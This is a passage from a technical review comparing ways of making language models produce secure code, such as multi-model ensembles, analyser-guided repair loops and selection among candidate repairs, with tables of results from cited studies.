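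### Less variety after training

Training can also reduce how much a selector can later help. Wu and colleagues report how often one program solves a HumanEval+ task and how often at least one of ten does. Training CodeLlama-7B with ProSec left the first rate at 26.0% but lowered the second from 57.3% to 34.8%, because the model's programs had become much more alike. A perfect selector choosing among ten programs would have raised the solve rate by 31 percentage points before the training and by 9 after it.

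SecCoderX had a similar but milder effect on some tests. On MBPP+, CodeLlama's pass rate rose from 37.6% to 42.1% for one program but fell from 67.2% to 62.7% for ten. On HumanEval+, both rates rose. These figures measure whether the code works, and nobody has yet published equivalent figures for security. Losing variety does no harm when the model's usual solution to a task is secure, but when that solution is vulnerable, sampling again is less likely to produce a better one.

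## Adding different programs: several models, review and repair

When every program in a pool has the same vulnerability, one remedy is to retrain the model with preference training on contrasting pairs. A developer who can't do that can add programs from other models or have a model revise a program after a review.

### Pools drawn from several models

Sabir, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?*, compared ten ways of combining models, using the MULTI-LLMSecCodeEval framework. Their first task set, SecLLMEval, has 112 C and Python tasks, chosen because several models often wrote insecure code for them. The second, SecLLMHolmes, has 106 tasks based on samples of vulnerable code. The generators were CodeLlama-7B, Mistral-7B, a Llama 3 model and GPT-3.5, and each wrote one program per task at temperature 0. The table shows the share of final programs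 in which CodeQL found no vulnerability. The single-model averages are calculated from the reported gains.

| Pipeline | How it works | SecLLMEval | SecLLMHolmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | One model writes (average of four) | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| P2 | Four models write, CodeQL filters | 79.5% | 98.1% |
| P3 | One model writes, GPT-4o repairs | 77.7–82.1% | 86.8–94.3% |
| P4 | As P2, with repair of the strongest program as a fallback | 92.9% | 94.3% |
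| P5 | As P2, with several models writing repairs | 95.5% | 94.3% |
| P6 | A model looks for flaws and repairs them | 61.4% | 77.4% |
| P7 | Models cross-check each other's verdicts | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| P8 | Models take a majority vote | 57.1% | 79.2% |
| P9 | Models debate | 68.8% | 78.3% |
| P10 | P5 combined with P7 | 97.3% | 99.1% |

The ensembles choose a whole program and, in some pipelines, have a model edit it. They don't splice together parts of different programs.

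Sabir and colleagues report gains of up to 47.3% with static analysis and 8.9% to 22.3% from collaboration between models alone, measured in percentage points above the single-model average on SecLLMEval. In relative terms, the largest gain would be 98%. On SecLLMHolmes, the four pipelines without an analyser (P6 to P9) changed the rate by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. The SecLLMEval average is also a weak baseline, because CodeLlama alone scored 60.7%. A developer already using CodeLlama would gain 35 points from P5, rather than the 47 points measured against the average.

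The design doesn't separate the effect of using several models from the effect of filtering with CodeQL. Because CodeQL both filters the programs and grades the result, P2's 79.5% is the share of tasks on which at least one of the four programs passed CodeQL's checks. To measure how much the variety of models added, Sabir and colleagues would have needed to sample one model four times and filter those programs with CodeQL too.

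Two other comparisons give partial evidence on whether using different models helps. P3, with one generator and a repair step, did about as well on SecLLMEval as choosing among four models. In a separate test on SecLLMEval, the larger model GPT-OSS, with repair, left 2.7% of programs insecure, while P10, with three small models, left 3.6%. On SecLLMHolmes, GPT-OSS left 27.4% insecure and P10 left 1.9%. Using different models may therefore matter a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

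Differences of a few tasks between pipelines mean little. P4 is P2 with a fallback repair added, which should not make it worse, yet it scored four tasks lower than P2 on SecLLMHolmes, so something else probably changed between the runs. P10 beat P5 by only two tasks on SecLLMEval. Sabir and colleagues also tried Bandit as a grader, but it passed all 74 Python programs, so it provided no useful check. They didn't test whether any of the programs worked.

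*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) measured how much combining models could improve correctness. Ten models each wrote several programs per problem, and a perfect selector would have solved up to 83% more problems than the best single model. Selecting the programs most similar to the rest worked badly, because models often made the same mistake. Favouring dissimilar programs captured up to 95% of the possible gain, but it returned a shortlist, not a single program. Selecting by similarity would probably have the same problem with security, where the typical program may be the vulnerable one. Mixing models also can't help much on tasks that nearly every model gets wrong, and in *SPLASH* the task explained far more of the variation in security than the model did.

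### Revising a program after a review

Unlike a fresh sample, a review can tell the model what is wrong with its program. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) tested this on 1,404 prompts in eight programming languages. In Reflexion, a model reads feedback on its earlier attempts before trying again. In this study, the feedback came from the Insecure Code Detector, a static analyser. In each of three rounds, the model received the task, its previous programs and the CWE types found in them, and wrote a revision.

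| Secure programs (%) | First program | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 72.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 69.6 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| Codestral-22B | 71.9 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 71.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 68.3 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| Average | 70.7 | 76.7 | 78.4 | 79.4 |

About two-thirds of the average gain came in the first round. After three rounds, the number of insecure programs had fallen by only 30%, although the models had received the analyser's reports of the weaknesses it found. The reduction was 43% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 13% for OpenCoder.

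Revision also made some secure programs insecure. Datta and colleagues report these regressions as a share of all prompts, which understates the risk to a secure program. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the share was below 1% in the first round, or less than 1.4% of previously secure programs. In the third round, regressions were around 1% to 2% of all prompts, or roughly 1% to 2.5% of secure programs. Qwen2.5-Coder's security rate rose by 1.6 points in that round, so regressions offset about 40% to 55% of the repairs. A developer can avoid most regressions by leaving a program alone once the analyser passes it. Datta and colleagues recommend further rounds only for programs that remain insecure.

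The same analyser gave the feedback and graded the revisions, so the revisions may avoid the patterns it detects without removing the underlying flaws. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to vulnerabilities, because incomplete code and plain-text answers counted as insecure. The study also didn't test whether the code worked.

### The cost in working code

Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) measured security and function on the same revised programs in *RiskyPy*. They generated 101 Python tasks that a small model could solve but that led GPT-4o-mini to write code with at least one warning from Bandit or Semgrep, another static analyser. They then tested two defences on two other models. Bandit-Refine asks for a repair only when Bandit reports a problem. Self-Feedback always has the model review and rewrite its own program. GPT-5.1 judged whether the programs worked. Dashes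 mark combinations that the paper's text does not report.

| Programs (%) | Qwen3-4B: original | Bandit-Refine | Self-Feedback | Seed-Coder-8B: original | Bandit-Refine | Self-Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 57.4 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 72.3 | 37.6 | 22.8 |
| No Bandit warnings | 9.9 | 52.5 | – | 5.0 | 59.4 | – |
| Working, no Bandit warnings | 3.0 | 17.8 | – | 2.0 | 25.7 | – |
| No Semgrep warnings | 32.7 | 79.2 | – | 34.6 | 83.2 | – |
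| Working, no Semgrep warnings | 19.8 | – | 7.9 | 21.8 | – | 11.9 |

Bandit-Refine roughly halved the share of working programs. It still increased the share that both worked and passed Bandit, but Bandit had guided the repairs. Semgrep is a more independent check, but the figures don't show whether the share of programs that worked without a Semgrep warning rose or fell. For Qwen3-4B, that share was 19.8% before repair and between 8.9% and 29.7% after. The range for Seed-Coder also includes its original rate.

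Self-Feedback was clearly harmful. It removed about 70% of the working programs, and fewer programs both worked and satisfied Semgrep after the review than before it. These are small models, and it is hard to judge whether a program works. Three human reviewers given the same 30 programs rejected as few as 3 and as many as 24. But their majority verdict matched GPT-5.1's in 26 of 29 cases, and the losses are too large for a few wrong verdicts to explain.

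### Choosing among several repairs

If a single repair often breaks a program, a developer can generate several and choose among them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *SYNTHFIX* with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which they had first trained to repair code. Each bug had 16 candidate repairs, including the greedy repair, which the model writes by taking the most probable token at every step. The selector scored candidates on evidence such as compilation, static analysis and the tests available to it, and kept the greedy repair unless another candidate scored higher. The researchers measured success with separate hidden tests.

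| Bugs repaired | CodeFlaws (C, 389 bugs) | pyrepair (Python, 115 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy repair | 50 (12.9%) | 79 (68.7%) |
| Random pick | 41 (10.5%) | – |
| Selector | 66 (17.0%) | 100 (87.0%) |
| Perfect pick | 86 (22.1%) | 104 (90.4%) |

On CodeFlaws, the selector closed 56% of the gap between a random pick and the best possible pick. It closed 44% of the gap when measured from the greedy repair, which was better than a random pick. But for 303 of the 389 bugs, none of the 16 candidates was correct, so producing a correct repair was a bigger problem than recognising one.

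Zhang and colleagues write that their rule can never do worse than the greedy repair. This holds for the selector's score, but a candidate can pass more of the available tests than the greedy repair and still fail a hidden test that it passes.

The CodeFlaws bugs concern correctness, not security. The paper's security set has only 16 programs, so the average improvement of 6.2 points amounts to one extra program per model. Security scans had also helped select those repairs before Semgrep graded them.

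### Revision and selection at equal compute

To show that revision beats selection, an experiment would have to give both methods the same model, tasks and budget. Some runs would revise the first program, while others would generate new programs and choose among them with the same analyser that supplies the feedback for revision. The experiment would then grade the results with function and security tests that neither method had used. The budget should cover reviews and scans as well as writing, but few studies count them, as *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out. In the ten-pipeline study by Sabir and colleagues, one CodeQL scan took 136 seconds, about 49 times as long as writing a program.

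Neither that study nor those of Reflexion, RiskyPy and SynthFix made this comparison. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) came closer for correctness, giving every method up to eight retries on 378 Python tasks. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, showing the model its failed program and the test results raised success from 56.6% to 68.8%, while sampling again from scratch raised it to 74.9% with half as many tokens. The 3B model also did better with fresh samples, and the 7B model did about equally well either way. Models that saw their failed program often copied it. Between 33% and 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh samples.

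*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found the opposite for stronger models. Repair matched or beat five independent samples for three of the four models, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens across all four. The repairs ran at temperature 0 and the samples at 0.8, so feedback was not the only difference. Repair should have a larger advantage for a vulnerability that appears in every sample than for an ordinary bug, because sampling again will usually reproduce the vulnerability.

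*SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on security. They used functional and security tests to evaluate repair on tasks for which at least one of five programs worked but was insecure. A static analyser checked each finished program, and the model rewrote flagged ones up to twice. They didn't test selection, but their figures limit what selection could have achieved. If 14.4% of single programs are secure and working, a set of five can include such a program on at most 5 × 14.4% = 72% of tasks.

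| Secure and working | One program | Upper limit for a perfect pick of five | After repair | Tokens for five programs | Tokens with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, CWEval | 14.4% | 72% | 84.6% | 19,300 | 8,200 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, SecCodeBench | 10.8% | 54% | 67.2% | 28,900 | 15,500 |
| Gemma-4-26B, CWEval | 4.5% | 23% | 96.1% | 17,800 | 7,400 |
| Gemma-4-26B, SecCodeBench | 8.6% | 43% | 77.3% | 15,600 | 7,300 |

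Repair beat even a perfect selector in all four cases and used about half the tokens or fewer. But the analyser had an unusual advantage, because a language model had written its rules after seeing these two generators' programs for the same tasks. When Han and colleagues wrote rules from half the tasks, the rules detected 97% of insecure programs in that half and only 7% in the other.

The main SecReason method inserts the warning while the model is still reasoning. With standard Semgrep rules, it produced secure, working code 27.7% of the time for Qwen and 23.2% for Gemma. A perfect pick from five programs would reach at most 63% and 35% on the same tasks, so the comparison between selection and SecReason with standard rules is unresolved. False warnings can also do harm. When Han and colleagues deliberately gave wrong warnings about secure code, repairing finished programs raised the rate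 of broken ones by 5 to 11 points.

Much of the benefit may come from telling the model which flaw to avoid, even without revision. Han and colleagues also described the relevant weakness and its remedy in the prompt before the model wrote any code. Single programs were then both secure and working 88% and 91% of the time on CWEval, and 65% and 68% on SecCodeBench. This was better than repair in one of the four cases and 3 to 10 points worse in the others, and it used fewer tokens. A developer who knows the likely weakness could therefore include this advice in the prompt and select among several of the resulting programs, though Han and colleagues didn't test that combination.
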